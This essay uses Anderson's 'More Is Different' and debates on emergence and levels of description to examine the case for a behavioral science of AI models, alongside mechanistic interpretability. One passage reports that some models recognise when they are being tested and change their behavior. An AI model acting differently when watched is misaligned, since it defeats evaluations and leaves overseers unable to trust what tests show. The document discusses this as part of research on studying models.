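# Levels of description and the "more is different" argument for a behavioral science of AI

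## What is a level of description, and what is the argument about AI?

A level of description is the vocabulary of entities and variables someone uses to describe a system. A physicist describes a crowded market in terms of particles and forces, a biologist in terms of cells and organs, and an economist in terms of buyers and prices. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, similarly defines a level as a system of concepts and categories through which one might describe or explain the world. Scientists and philosophers have argued for a century about how such levels relate, especially whether full knowledge of the lowest level would make the others unnecessary. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that it would not. Some AI researchers now use his reasoning to argue that understanding AI models requires a science of their behavior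 and psychology as well as an examination of their internal mechanisms.

### Language models and two ways of studying them

The models in question are mostly language models, programs that take in text and compute a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token's possible meanings, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the program picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats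 the process.

A network's weights, or parameters, are numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. They stay the same from one prompt (the text a user types in) to the next, and a large model has billions or even trillions of weights. Activations are the numbers that the network's internal components output when it processes a particular text, so they change with every prompt.

Developers set a language model's weights through training rather than by hand. They start with random values and have the model predict the next word of a vast body of text, trillions of times. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text but is not yet an assistant. Developers then fine-tune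 it on examples of instructions with good responses, and on human ratings of its answers. They train the more recent "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before answering.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. A model that gives good answers today may still fail to do this in other situations. Researchers want to know, for example, whether a model that refuses a dangerous request would also refuse it in disguise, or whether a model that reports honestly during a test would do so with real money at stake. Most of these questions are about situations nobody has tried yet.

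One approach, mechanistic interpretability, explains a network's outputs by finding the internal components and computations that produce them. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) say such an explanation must describe the parts of the mechanism, the causal interactions between them, and the organization that lets them produce the phenomenon. Researchers both read and alter activations. For example, they might record some activations on one prompt, paste them into the model's processing of another, and see how the output changes.

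The other way is a behavioral science of AI, which finds and tests regularities in what models do by varying their inputs, situations or training. The psychologist Tom Griffiths, whom Ananthaswamy quotes in *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence*, points out that cognitive scientists have been in this position for 70 years, studying a complex system with little evidence beyond its behavior.

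Behavioral experiments can still suggest how a model works internally. Griffiths and colleagues gave four models that handle both images and text a search task that psychologists use on people. When the target was a green dot among red dots, adding more red dots did not hurt the models' accuracy. When it was a green L among green Ts and red Ls, accuracy fell quickly as the number of letters grew. People who have to answer in a hurry show the same pattern, because they cannot check the items one by one. The researchers inferred that the models process the whole image at once and mix up which color belongs to which letter. That is a hypothesis about internal processing, and the experiment did not locate any component responsible for it. Millière and Buckner make the general point that two systems can match inputs to outputs in the same way by quite different means.

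### One refusal, described five times

The same event can be described very differently at different levels. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas, and the model declined, opening with "I apologize", as it usually does. It will write an advertisement for either product alone.

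At the level of weights, the refusal is arithmetic. The description is an enormous table of numbers and the order in which to multiply and add them. Anyone who did the arithmetic on this prompt would get the token "I". The model uses the same table for every other prompt, so nothing in it singles out this refusal.

A description in terms of activations covers what happened in the network on this occasion. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million "features", units that are inactive most of the time and often correspond to a recognizable concept. They found that features for particular dangers feed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful requests, and that these trigger the refusal. They guess that the model learned the separate categories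 of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connected them. The substitute network is an imperfect copy of the original, and the team estimates that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

A description at the level of an algorithm leaves out the features and keeps only the steps: identify what the mixture does, class the request as harmful, and begin an apology. A network with entirely different weights could follow the same steps. This description also simplifies what happens. On 200 varied harmful prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals, grouped in a number of loose clusters, which suggests something more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

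A description of the model's disposition says what the model tends to do, without listing any steps. An example would be "this model tends to refuse when an answer would help someone make a poisonous gas." This description covers even requests that no one has ever typed, and someone can check it without access to the weights.

The broadest description refers to a persona, a bundle of correlated traits that a language model can enact. At this level, the refusal is one expression of the assistant character that fine-tuning produced, along with a polite tone and a readiness to admit ignorance. The same network acts differently outside that character. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without conversation formatting, it named pickleball. When they put the question to the assistant, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of such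 a sports figure.

All five descriptions can be true at once. They differ in how much detail they leave out and in which other events they group with this one.

### Three things called "levels"

People use the word "level" for at least three different orderings, and arguments about AI slide easily from one to another.

The most familiar way to order levels is by size or composition, where the things at one level make up the things at the next. Atoms make up molecules and molecules make up cells; in a language model, neurons and attention heads make up layers, and the layers make up the network. In 1958, the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed six such levels, from elementary particles to social groups, and assigned a science to each. Nature doesn't divide into levels this neatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) gives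 the example of blood, a tissue that contains water directly, with no cells in between. A bigger thing also isn't necessarily at a higher level than a smaller one. List cites the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's remark that a slab of marble is not a higher entity than the pieces of marble in it.

Levels can also differ in how fine-grained they are. Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed states of a system with fewer, broader ones. In List's exact definition, each level sorts all possible states into classes, and two states share a class if they have the same description in that level's vocabulary. The notation *x* ~L *y* means that states *x* and *y* are in the same class at level L. Level H is higher than level L if *x* ~L *y* always implies *x* ~H *y*, but not the other way round. L therefore has every distinction that H has, and some that H lacks.

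The temperature of a gas is a standard example of a coarser description, because vast numbers of molecular arrangements share one temperature. The temperature and the complete list of molecular positions both describe the whole bottle of gas, so the difference in level doesn't depend on size. Some levels can't be ranked against each other. For example, biology and geology may each be coarser than physics without either being coarser than the other.

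David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers, used "levels" in a different sense. He held that to fully understand any information-processing device, we have to answer three kinds of question about it. He explained them using a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982).

The computational level concerns what problem the device solves and why it solves that one. The cash register adds, and Marr derived this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods and splitting them into two piles should not affect the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions provably define addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the device represents numbers and what procedure it uses to combine them. For instance, it might use ordinary digits, add from the right, and carry. The implementation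 level concerns the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's transistors, and two programmers once used wooden Tinkertoys to build a machine that plays tic-tac-toe.

Marr thought the three levels were only loosely connected, so some phenomena need explaining at just one or two of them. The number of levels is not fixed, since Marr (1976) had listed four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*.

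In *Levels*, Craver treats these levels as different descriptions of the same system, not as larger and smaller objects. Objects of very different sizes can act on each other, as when a five-millimeter louse fastens onto a thirteen-meter whale. But when the levels are descriptions of one system, he reasons, it is awkward to say that an algorithm causes the computation it carries out, or that the hardware causes the algorithm. By the same reasoning, a model's weights do not act on its persona, because talk of the weights and talk of the persona both describe the same network.

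Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's scheme to AI in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. They place the training objective at the computational level, the model's learned representations and procedures at the algorithmic level, and its neurons and circuits at the implementation level. Dispositions and personas have no obvious place in this scheme, since neither is a problem the model solves or a procedure for solving one. When people in the AI debate call them "higher-level", the term fits best in the sense of "coarser-grained".

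### The argument

Reductionism is the thesis that a system's parts, and the laws they obey, determine everything the system does. The mechanists, a school of early twentieth-century biologists, believed this about living things, and also believed that chemistry and physics would one day explain life completely. One can accept that the parts determine the behavior and still doubt that anybody could work out the behavior from the parts. Anderson's essay depends on this distinction. For a language model, the reductionist thesis is hardly in dispute, because the weights, the input and the random draw that selects each token together determine the output.

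The argument for a behavioral science of AI therefore starts from what researchers can work out. It has four premises.

1. Knowledge of a model's parts does not in practice yield knowledge of its behavior.
2. Models show stable regularities at higher levels of description.
3. Behavioral study can find those regularities.
4. The regularities hold in the situations that matter for safety.

The conclusion is that research should study the behavior and psychology of AI models.

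How strong the opening premise is depends on what counts as a "part". If the parts are raw weights, the premise describes a common experience. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can read out every parameter and activation of a model and still be unable to predict its reply to a new prompt. Millière and Buckner observe that one could in principle write down a whole model as a single mathematical function, and that this would explain nothing about what it does in a specific context. Keller and Eisenmann apply Marr's three levels to language models. People know the hardware, the code and the training objective, which seems to provide an answer at every level, yet capabilities that nobody foresaw keep appearing. (The code specifies the matrix multiplications but not the procedure that the network learned to carry out with them.) If "parts" also includes features and circuits of the kind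 that Lindsey and colleagues trace, the premise is much bolder, because interpretability researchers hope that those parts will support predictions.

The claim about regularities has a precedent in the philosophy of biology, where William Wimsatt proposed that levels are the scales at which regularity and predictability peak. On a plot of predictability against scale, each level would appear as a peak. Craver says nobody has tested this for nature as a whole. For language models, the corresponding question is whether predictability peaks at the level of dispositions or personas.

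Ku and colleagues report a regularity of this kind in GPT-4, a model released in 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. Ku and colleagues had predicted such an effect from the training objective alone. But developers have since replaced GPT-4 several times, so anyone who calls a regularity "stable" has to specify how long it lasts and across which models.

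Behavioral study is attractive partly because outsiders can often examine nothing else. The companies behind many leading models keep the weights and training data private. The difficulty, an old one in psychology, is distinguishing competence from performance. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because of how the experimenter worded the question, and the experimenter has to design the test to distinguish between these causes.

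The premise about safety is a separate claim, because a regularity can hold in the laboratory and fail outside it. One reason it might fail is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to the summary in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly.

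The conclusion can be read in two ways. It can mean that researchers should study behavior as well as mechanisms. Ku and colleagues hold something like this, since their program includes circuits and neurons along with behavioral experiments. Or it can mean that researchers should study behavior instead of mechanisms, or at least move most of their people and money to behavioral research. Millière and Buckner would resist the "instead of" reading, since they hold that serious research on what these models can do must go beyond behavioral tests. That reading also depends on how much each kind of research returns for the effort, which none of the four premises covers.

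## What did Anderson argue in "More Is Different"?

The question of which research deserves people and money also motivated Anderson's essay. He was a solid-state physicist, studying how huge numbers of atoms behave together in metals, magnets and crystals. Many physicists thought particle physics was the deeper subject. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) tried to show that this ranking depends on a bad inference. The four-page essay, published in *Science*, grew out of a lecture he gave in California in 1967.

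### Reduction without construction

Anderson criticized a distinction that the physicist Victor Weisskopf had drawn between "intensive" research, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" research, which explains phenomena using known laws. Weisskopf counted high-energy physics and much of nuclear physics as intensive, and solid-state physics, plasma physics and perhaps biology as extensive. Anderson had heard a leading materials scientist quote Weisskopf on this distinction at a meeting on "fundamental problems in condensed matter physics". The speaker urged the audience to accept that there were few or no such problems and that only extensive science was left, which he seemed to equate with designing devices.

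The reasoning behind this attitude is that if everything obeys the same fundamental laws, only the people working on those laws are studying anything fundamental. Anderson fully accepted the premise that everything obeys the same laws, which he called reductionism. He said he was not relying on cases where large scales bring in different basic laws, as when astronomers need general relativity. All the ordinary matter in his examples obeys simple electrodynamics and quantum theory.

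Anderson argued that someone who can reduce everything to simple laws may still be unable to "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". He called the belief that one could do this the "constructionist" hypothesis, and said that it breaks down because of scale and complexity. Large collections of particles have properties that nobody would find by extrapolating from a few particles, and he thought research on those properties was as fundamental as any other.

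Anderson ordered the sciences so that the elementary entities of each obey the laws of the one below. From the bottom, the order runs through particle physics, many-body physics, chemistry, molecular biology, and cell biology, and further up through physiology, psychology, and the social sciences. The entities at each level are mostly made of those at the level below. He argued that no science in this order is "just applied" science from the level below, because each needs new laws and concepts, and finding them takes as much inspiration and creativity as it did at the level below.

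### Broken symmetry in molecules

Anderson drew his evidence from his own field, where he thought physicists had begun to work out how a change in quantity becomes a change in kind through the theory of broken symmetry. A system has a symmetry if it looks the same from different viewpoints. The symmetry in his molecular examples is parity, the equivalence of left-handed and right-handed viewpoints.

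Anderson began with ammonia, NH₃. Chemists describe the molecule as a pyramid with a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the top and three positively charged hydrogen atoms at the base. A molecule of that shape should have an electric dipole moment, meaning that its positive and negative charges are separated along some direction. As a graduate student, he found this strange, because his nuclear physics professor was teaching that nothing has a dipole moment.

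The professor's proof applied only to stationary states, which do not change over time, and the pyramid does change. The nitrogen atom can pass through the triangle of hydrogens by quantum tunneling, in which particles cross a barrier they don't have the energy to climb over. This turns the pyramid inside out about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second.

Let L be the state of an ammonia molecule with the nitrogen on the left of the hydrogens, and R the state with it on the right. A mirror swaps L and R. A molecule that starts in L soon tunnels to R, so neither state is stationary. The stationary states are the equal mixtures (L + R)/√2 and (L − R)/√2. The mirror leaves the first unchanged and reverses the sign of the second, which makes no physical difference. In both mixtures, the opposite dipole moments of L and R cancel. The two mixtures differ slightly in energy, and the inversion frequency is this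 difference, ΔE, divided by Planck's constant.

So ammonia obeys the symmetry theorem, and its symmetry is not yet broken. Anderson used the example to make a point about method. He challenged readers to predict the inversion from the laws of quantum mechanics without using the pyramidal structure, which no stationary state has. The challenge is a good one, but he did not prove that it was impossible to meet.

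He then turned to heavier molecules. Hydrogen phosphide, PH₃, weighs twice as much as ammonia and, by Anderson's figure, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride, PF₃, is heavier still, and nobody had observed it inverting at a measurable rate, though in theory it would invert in a reasonable time. These two cases show that a symmetry can hold in theory but matter less and less in practice. They don't yet show that *more* is different, since all three molecules have four atoms.

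Sugar has more atoms, about 40, and its molecules never invert at normal temperatures, either by tunneling or through thermal motion. Every sugar molecule made by a living thing also twists in the same direction. Chemists describing sugar therefore have to ignore parity. In Anderson's phrase, the symmetry laws have been "not repealed, but broken". But when chemists synthesize sugar near thermal equilibrium, they get left-handed and right-handed molecules in equal numbers, so the symmetry survives in the average. The example shows that symmetrical laws can leave a molecule stuck in one of two unsymmetrical states, and that which state it is in depends on its history.

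### Crystals, infinite systems and superconductors

In some crystals the symmetry breaks without any help from living things. Many crystals have a dipole moment in every unit cell, the small block of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal. This arrangement has the lowest energy. The reverse arrangement has the same energy, but the crystal is too large for heat or tunneling to convert one into the other within the age of the universe.

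The positions of the atoms in a crystal break another symmetry. The laws of physics treat every point in space alike, but a crystal has atoms at some points and none at others. The atoms have the least energy when they keep fixed positions relative to one another, so solids are rigid, and a push on one end moves the whole body. Anderson counted this rigidity, like sound waves, among the effects of the broken symmetry. Crystals prove that a large system can have less symmetry than the laws governing it, but they are weaker evidence that large systems are hard to predict. Anderson admitted that scientists had worked out the regularity of crystals in the mid-nineteenth century without complicated reasoning.

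Physicists get from "not within the age of the universe" to "never" by an idealization in which the number of particles, N, grows without limit (N → ∞). ΔE shrinks as N grows and reaches zero only in the limit. In that limit, L and R are themselves stationary states, so a system can stay lopsided forever under symmetrical laws.

Phase transitions such as freezing involve the same limit. Physicists calculate a system's thermal properties from its free energy, F = −kT ln Σ exp(−Eᵢ/kT), where T is the temperature, k is a constant of nature, and the sum runs over all the system's possible states, with energies Eᵢ. If the sum has finitely many terms, F changes smoothly with temperature, so a mathematically sharp transition requires an infinite system. A glass of water is finite, but it holds so many molecules that the infinite case describes its freezing almost perfectly. Anderson called the limit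 "not only convenient but essential". Philosophers still dispute whether it makes phase transitions impossible to derive, even in principle.

Anderson used atomic nuclei to explain why the limit matters for discovery. Until about 1950 physicists pictured the nucleus as a featureless round ball. Then they realized that it can be shaped like a football or a plate, which changes the energies it can absorb. Strictly speaking, three or four or ten particles whirling around each other have no definite shape. But physicists knew how a large football-shaped object would rotate and vibrate, and they recognized an imperfect version of that pattern in nuclei without needing a new fundamental law. He said that someone who started with only the laws and a computer would have to do two impossible things: solve a problem about infinitely many bodies, and then apply the answer to a finite system.

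Anderson's most dramatic case is superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry electric current without resistance when they are cold enough. According to Anderson, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it 30 years before John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did so in 1957. Martin writes in *Fundamental Disputations*, a history of these quarrels, that failing to explain superconductivity was almost a rite of passage for leading theorists. Anderson pointed out in 2001 that neither Einstein nor Feynman had managed to explain it.

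The 30-year delay is good evidence that people can know the laws and still miss what follows from them. But physicists did eventually explain superconductivity in terms of electrons, as a reductionist would expect. The episode suggests that the whole is hard to predict from its parts in advance, but it doesn't show that the parts fail to explain the whole afterwards. The same pattern appeared after 1986, when experimenters discovered copper-oxide materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures. Julian (2002), in *Simplicity of the complex*, noted that theorists still had no agreed explanation 15 years later, although experiments had described the phenomenon well.

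### The cautious parts of the essay

Anderson became more tentative as he moved to higher levels of organization. After crystals, he considered systems that are regular but carry information, such as DNA or a line of type, then systems with regular rhythms in time, then systems whose parts specialize. He described this as piling "speculation on speculation". He wrote that at some point one has to stop talking about decreasing symmetry and start calling it increasing complication. So the theory of broken symmetry, the essay's only worked-out account of how new properties arise, covers only the lowest levels.

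Anderson wrote that there may be "no useful parallel" between the way complexity appears in many-body physics and chemistry and the way it appears in biology and culture. His one exception was the general remark that the relation between a system and its parts is "intellectually a one-way street". Anyone applying the essay to minds, markets or AI models can cite that remark as support, but not the physics of ammonia and crystals.

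Anderson's argument also supports research on parts. He expected synthesis, or building up from the parts, to be "all but impossible", but he thought analysis, or taking a system apart, could be fruitful in all kinds of ways. One of his examples was the Josephson effect, in which the quantum waves of two superconductors interfere with each other. Brian Josephson would probably not have discovered it without understanding the broken symmetry in superconductors. Another example was genetics, where the reduction to biochemistry had given biology "a whole new aspect".

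Anderson disagreed with a fellow physicist, Brian Pippard, who had recently advised scientists to cultivate their own valleys and not to build roads over the mountains between the sciences. Anderson wrote that such roads are often the quickest shortcut to another part of one's own science, though nobody can see them from inside a single science. He objected only to expecting the lower science to replace the higher one. For example, he complained of molecular biologists who seemed determined to reduce everything about human beings, from the common cold to the religious instinct, to "only" chemistry. He thought there were more levels of organization between DNA and human behavior than between DNA and quantum electrodynamics.

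Martin points out that Anderson's wording is about what people can do in practice. "All but impossible" is a hedge, and calling the street one-way "intellectually" leaves open whether it is one-way in nature. In 1974 another physicist, Max Dresden, made the bolder claim that descriptions at different scales are independent of each other in principle.

### Weinberg's reply and the fight over funding

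The best-known reply came from Steven Weinberg, a particle physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for unifying electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force. In 1987 the US government wanted to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator about 53 miles around, at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. Weinberg testified to Congress in favor of it and Anderson against it.

Weinberg (1987), in *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*, conceded much of Anderson's argument. He did not expect particle physics to absorb the other sciences, and he thought solid-state physicists and biologists probably already knew all the particle physics they needed. He agreed that higher levels need new concepts, and he cited "More Is Different" for the point. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, he wrote, nobody could recognize turbulence or temperature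 in the vast amount of data it produced.

Weinberg's disagreement with Anderson was about explanation. When scientists ask why a generalization is true, the answer usually includes accidents of circumstance and deeper generalizations. For instance, Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, even though Kepler's came first and helped Newton find his own. Weinberg pictured an arrow between each generalization and whatever explains it. He argued that anyone who keeps asking "why?" eventually arrives at the physics of the very small. He called this "objective reductionism" and said that it describes nature rather than any research program. Nature could have turned out otherwise, and as late as the 1920s, Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger thought that the known laws of physics were inadequate for understanding life.

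Weinberg acknowledged that the phrase "in principle" was a weak point in his view. Physicists can calculate how two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. They can't do this for DNA, but they have a method that would work on a big enough computer. He wrote that they did not even have a method for the uranium nucleus. He was still convinced that the theory of quarks explains how nuclei behave, but he admitted that he was not really sure what he meant by this.

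Weinberg took the argument up again in a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books, using the weather as an example. A forecaster may do better to think about cold fronts than about molecules, but cold fronts have no independent laws, because they behave as they do on account of the properties of air and water vapor. He said the same of psychology, whose principles scientists must ultimately understand through the brain. But he left the choice of method open, so his downward arrows do not imply that psychologists should study neurons first. He wrote that it "may or may not be silly" to pursue reductionist research on systems as heavily shaped by history as brains are.

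Money was part of the quarrel from the beginning. Martin reports that in 1970 the US government spent about four times as much on particle physics as on basic solid-state research, yet the American Physical Society's solid-state division had more than twice as many members as its particle division. Anderson later said that the essay came from "a buildup of resentment and discontent" among physicists like him. If "fundamental" meant "important", and important research got the funding, then physicists had a financial reason to care which fields were called fundamental. The rivalry explains why the argument was heated, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can work out the whole from the parts. Weinberg said that his arrows of explanation did not settle whether the Superconducting Super Collider was worth $4.4 billion.

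Anderson's claims also grew blunter in front of politicians. In 1972 he said people could hardly hope to derive the higher laws. In 1991 he told a House of Representatives task force that the laws of complex matter were "simply independent" of those that particle physicists discover. Martin attributes the change to the demands of a public fight.

Congress cancelled the collider in 1993. In an interview with Matthews (2012), *Questions and answers with Philip W. Anderson*, Anderson protested that people wrongly blamed him, since he had testified to the Senate and it was the House that killed the project. He seems to have forgotten the task force. Weinberg recalled that Anderson's Senate testimony was so "scrupulously honest" that it probably helped the collider more than it hurt (quoted in Woit, 2013, *Anderson 90th*).

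### Anderson's later views

Many people now treat the 1972 essay as a founding text on emergence, but the word never appears in it. Anderson adopted the term later. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) described "More Is Different" as an early manifesto for a movement that derives complex behavior from simple origins, and gave superconductivity as the standard example of an emergent property. He also feared that a general science of complexity could end up like General Systems Theory, an earlier attempt at an overarching framework that he considered premature and intellectually lightweight. He wanted specific mechanisms and testable schemes, and welcomed any that connected two subjects, but thought scientists should not force the connection.

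Anderson (2002) answered Weinberg most directly in *Facing Up*, a review of a collection of Weinberg's essays. He wrote that he agreed with 99% of Weinberg's opinions and found the downward arrows comforting, but that the structure of science is "more web than tree". He argued that some broad generalizations, such as irreversibility, broken symmetry and adaptive evolution, connect many sciences at once and don't necessarily depend on the details of the underlying fields. He therefore rejected Weinberg's claim that biology and economics have no freestanding principles.

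This goes further than the 1972 essay, which was about how hard it is to derive one level from another. If adaptive evolution would work much the same way in creatures with a different chemistry, a complete account of our chemistry would leave out something general about evolution. Weinberg could reply that in each actual case the chemistry still explains why evolution happens. Both can be right, because Weinberg's arrows explain why a principle holds in a particular system, while Anderson's web is about why the same principle holds in so many different ones.

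## Are higher-level laws underivable in principle or only in practice?

Philosophers and mathematicians have tried to define more precisely the phrase "in principle", which troubled Weinberg, mostly in discussions of emergence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, an emergent whole depends on its parts but is also autonomous, with properties or laws of its own. Philosophers disagree about how autonomous it is.

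### Strong and weak emergence

Strong emergence is the view that some higher-level facts or powers do not follow from complete knowledge of the parts, even in principle. The philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic statement of this view in his 1925 book *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*. He thought there might be "trans-ordinal laws", basic laws that connect one level to the next and nobody could deduce from the lower level alone.

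Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, argues that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He gives two reasons. A colorblind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. Both arguments are controversial. Chalmers thinks that even if they succeed, brain states determine conscious states in our world, but through laws of nature that physics does not contain.

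Chalmers thinks that a being with unlimited intelligence could deduce everything else, including the facts of chemistry, biology and economics, from all the physical facts about all of space and time. But someone who knows where every atom is at every moment can work out where the molecules are without deriving any law of chemistry from the laws of physics. Chalmers therefore considers an intermediate possibility, in which higher-level facts do not follow from the low-level laws and the starting conditions. The low-level laws would then give incomplete predictions even about particles. He knows of no compelling evidence that this happens, and thinks it is most likely to happen in quantum measurement, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics.

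Weak emergence is a more modest idea. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers a system of parts that change according to some rule. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, such as the starting state, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule repeatedly to see what happens. Bedau's claim is about which derivations exist, regardless of what people know. Even a calculator of superhuman speed would have to go through the same steps.

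Bedau considered strong emergence logically possible, but "uncomfortably like magic" and irrelevant to science. He noted that for scientific support, its defenders all cited the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them then about 25 years old.

Anderson's argument requires only that people who know the laws of the parts will not, in practice, find the higher-level laws without studying the higher level. Chalmers uses "weak emergence" for something close to this, facts that are *unexpected* given the low-level principles. Anderson does not need strong emergence, in which wholes have basic powers of their own, and it would conflict with his premise that everything obeys the same fundamental laws. He also does not need Bedau's weak emergence, in which higher-level behavior can be derived only by step-by-step simulation. Superconductivity, his most dramatic example, does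 not seem to meet that definition, because Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained it with a theory, without simulating the electrons. Where Bedau's condition does hold, it strengthens Anderson's case, because no future theorist will find a way around the simulation.

### A glider in the Game of Life

Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. It consists of a grid of cells that all update at the same time according to the same rule. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbors, counting diagonals. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbors are alive. A living cell survives if two or three neighbors are alive, and otherwise dies.

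The pattern below has five living cells, marked #. Players call it a glider.

```
Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three die because each has only one living neighbor. The cell just above that left end and the cell below the middle of the row come alive because each has three living neighbors. The other three cells survive. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right.

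Some consequences of the rule are obvious. An empty grid stays empty, and a two-by-two block never changes, since each of its cells has three living neighbors and no cell outside it has more than two. But few people reading the rule would guess that a shape can travel across the grid, because the rule describes only cells and their neighbors, and no cell ever moves.

Anyone who has traced the four steps can predict where the glider will be later without running the rest. On an otherwise empty grid, it will be a million cells lower and a million cells to the right after four million steps. This small higher-level law fails when the glider runs into something else, such as an "eater", a pattern that destroys gliders.

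When Bedau wrote, nobody knew of such a shortcut for another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino. It grows irregularly, throws off gliders and scatters debris, and settles down only after 1,103 steps, in an area of 51 by 109 cells. The only known way to find this out was to run it. Bedau admitted that he couldn't prove there was no shortcut, and said that most claims of weak emergence also lacked proof. The evidence for them is that people have looked for shortcuts and found none.

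People can still find laws when emergence is weak. Bedau suggests filling many grids at random and counting how many produce a glider within 100 steps. Most do, and the exact proportion is a simple statistical law of the Game of Life. He says this kind of observation is generally the only way to discover such laws.

Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, reports a similar contrast in the Game of Life. Simple models of large-scale quantities predicted well once he fitted them to simulation data, but a model built from the rule for single cells failed. This is good evidence that observing the higher level can succeed where an obvious derivation fails, but weak evidence for the "strong emergence" of the title, because the simulations used only the rule and the starting cells.

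### Computational irreducibility

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), the physicist Stephen Wolfram treats physical processes as computations. Simulating every step will always show what a system does, but physicists usually hope for a quicker method, such as a formula that gives a planet's position on any date. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no quicker method exists, so that finding its state after a million steps requires simulating all of them or doing another computation that is just as long. He suggests that such processes are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to understand.

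The irreducibility thesis is about predicting the exact state of a system, down to every cell. It also assumes that one can compare the effort of different computations. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld call the definition somewhat loose because it is not always clear how to compare effort across different kinds of machine. Most of the evidence comes from experiments. Wolfram ran many automata and conjectured that most of the complicated-looking ones are irreducible.

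The few proofs depend on universality. An automaton is universal if it can carry out any computation, given the right starting cells. Conway proved that the Game of Life is universal, since streams of gliders can act as the signals in logic gates. A shortcut for predicting a universal automaton would therefore be a shortcut for predicting every computer program.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Because the Game of Life is universal, no algorithm can tell, for every starting grid, whether the pattern will ever settle down. This only rules out a method that works for every grid with no limit on the number of steps. People can still settle many particular cases, and they can answer any question about the first thousand steps by running them.

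### Undecidable magnets and energy gaps

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, set out to prove a strengthened form of Anderson's claim. They used the Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet. It is a grid of spins, each in state 0 or 1, in which only neighbors interact. The energy of an arrangement is

H = Σ c_xy s_x s_y + Σ M_x s_x,

where s_x is the state of the spin at position x, c_xy is the strength of the interaction between two neighbors, and M_x is an outside magnetic field. The ground state is the arrangement with the least energy. The magnetization, a large-scale property that physicists can measure, is the proportion of spins in state 1.

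In their proof, Gu and colleagues build a computer out of this magnet. They use small blocks of spins as logic gates. When a magnetic field fixes the input spins on one edge of a block, the lowest-energy arrangement has the correct output on the opposite edge. They repeat the blocks across an infinite grid, so that each row of blocks holds the next time step of a one-dimensional cellular automaton. They then add large "magnifier" blocks whose spins are all 0 or all 1, depending on a single input. This makes the magnetization of the whole grid depend on the proportion of the automaton's cells that are alive, averaged over all time. For universal automata, no algorithm can compute that proportion in every case, so no algorithm can compute the magnetization of every such grid from its interactions.

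The theorem assumes an infinite grid in exactly its lowest-energy state, with interactions the researchers chose for the proof. Gu and colleagues accept that many Ising systems with repeating interactions are solvable. They expect the result to hold above absolute zero too, but did not prove it.

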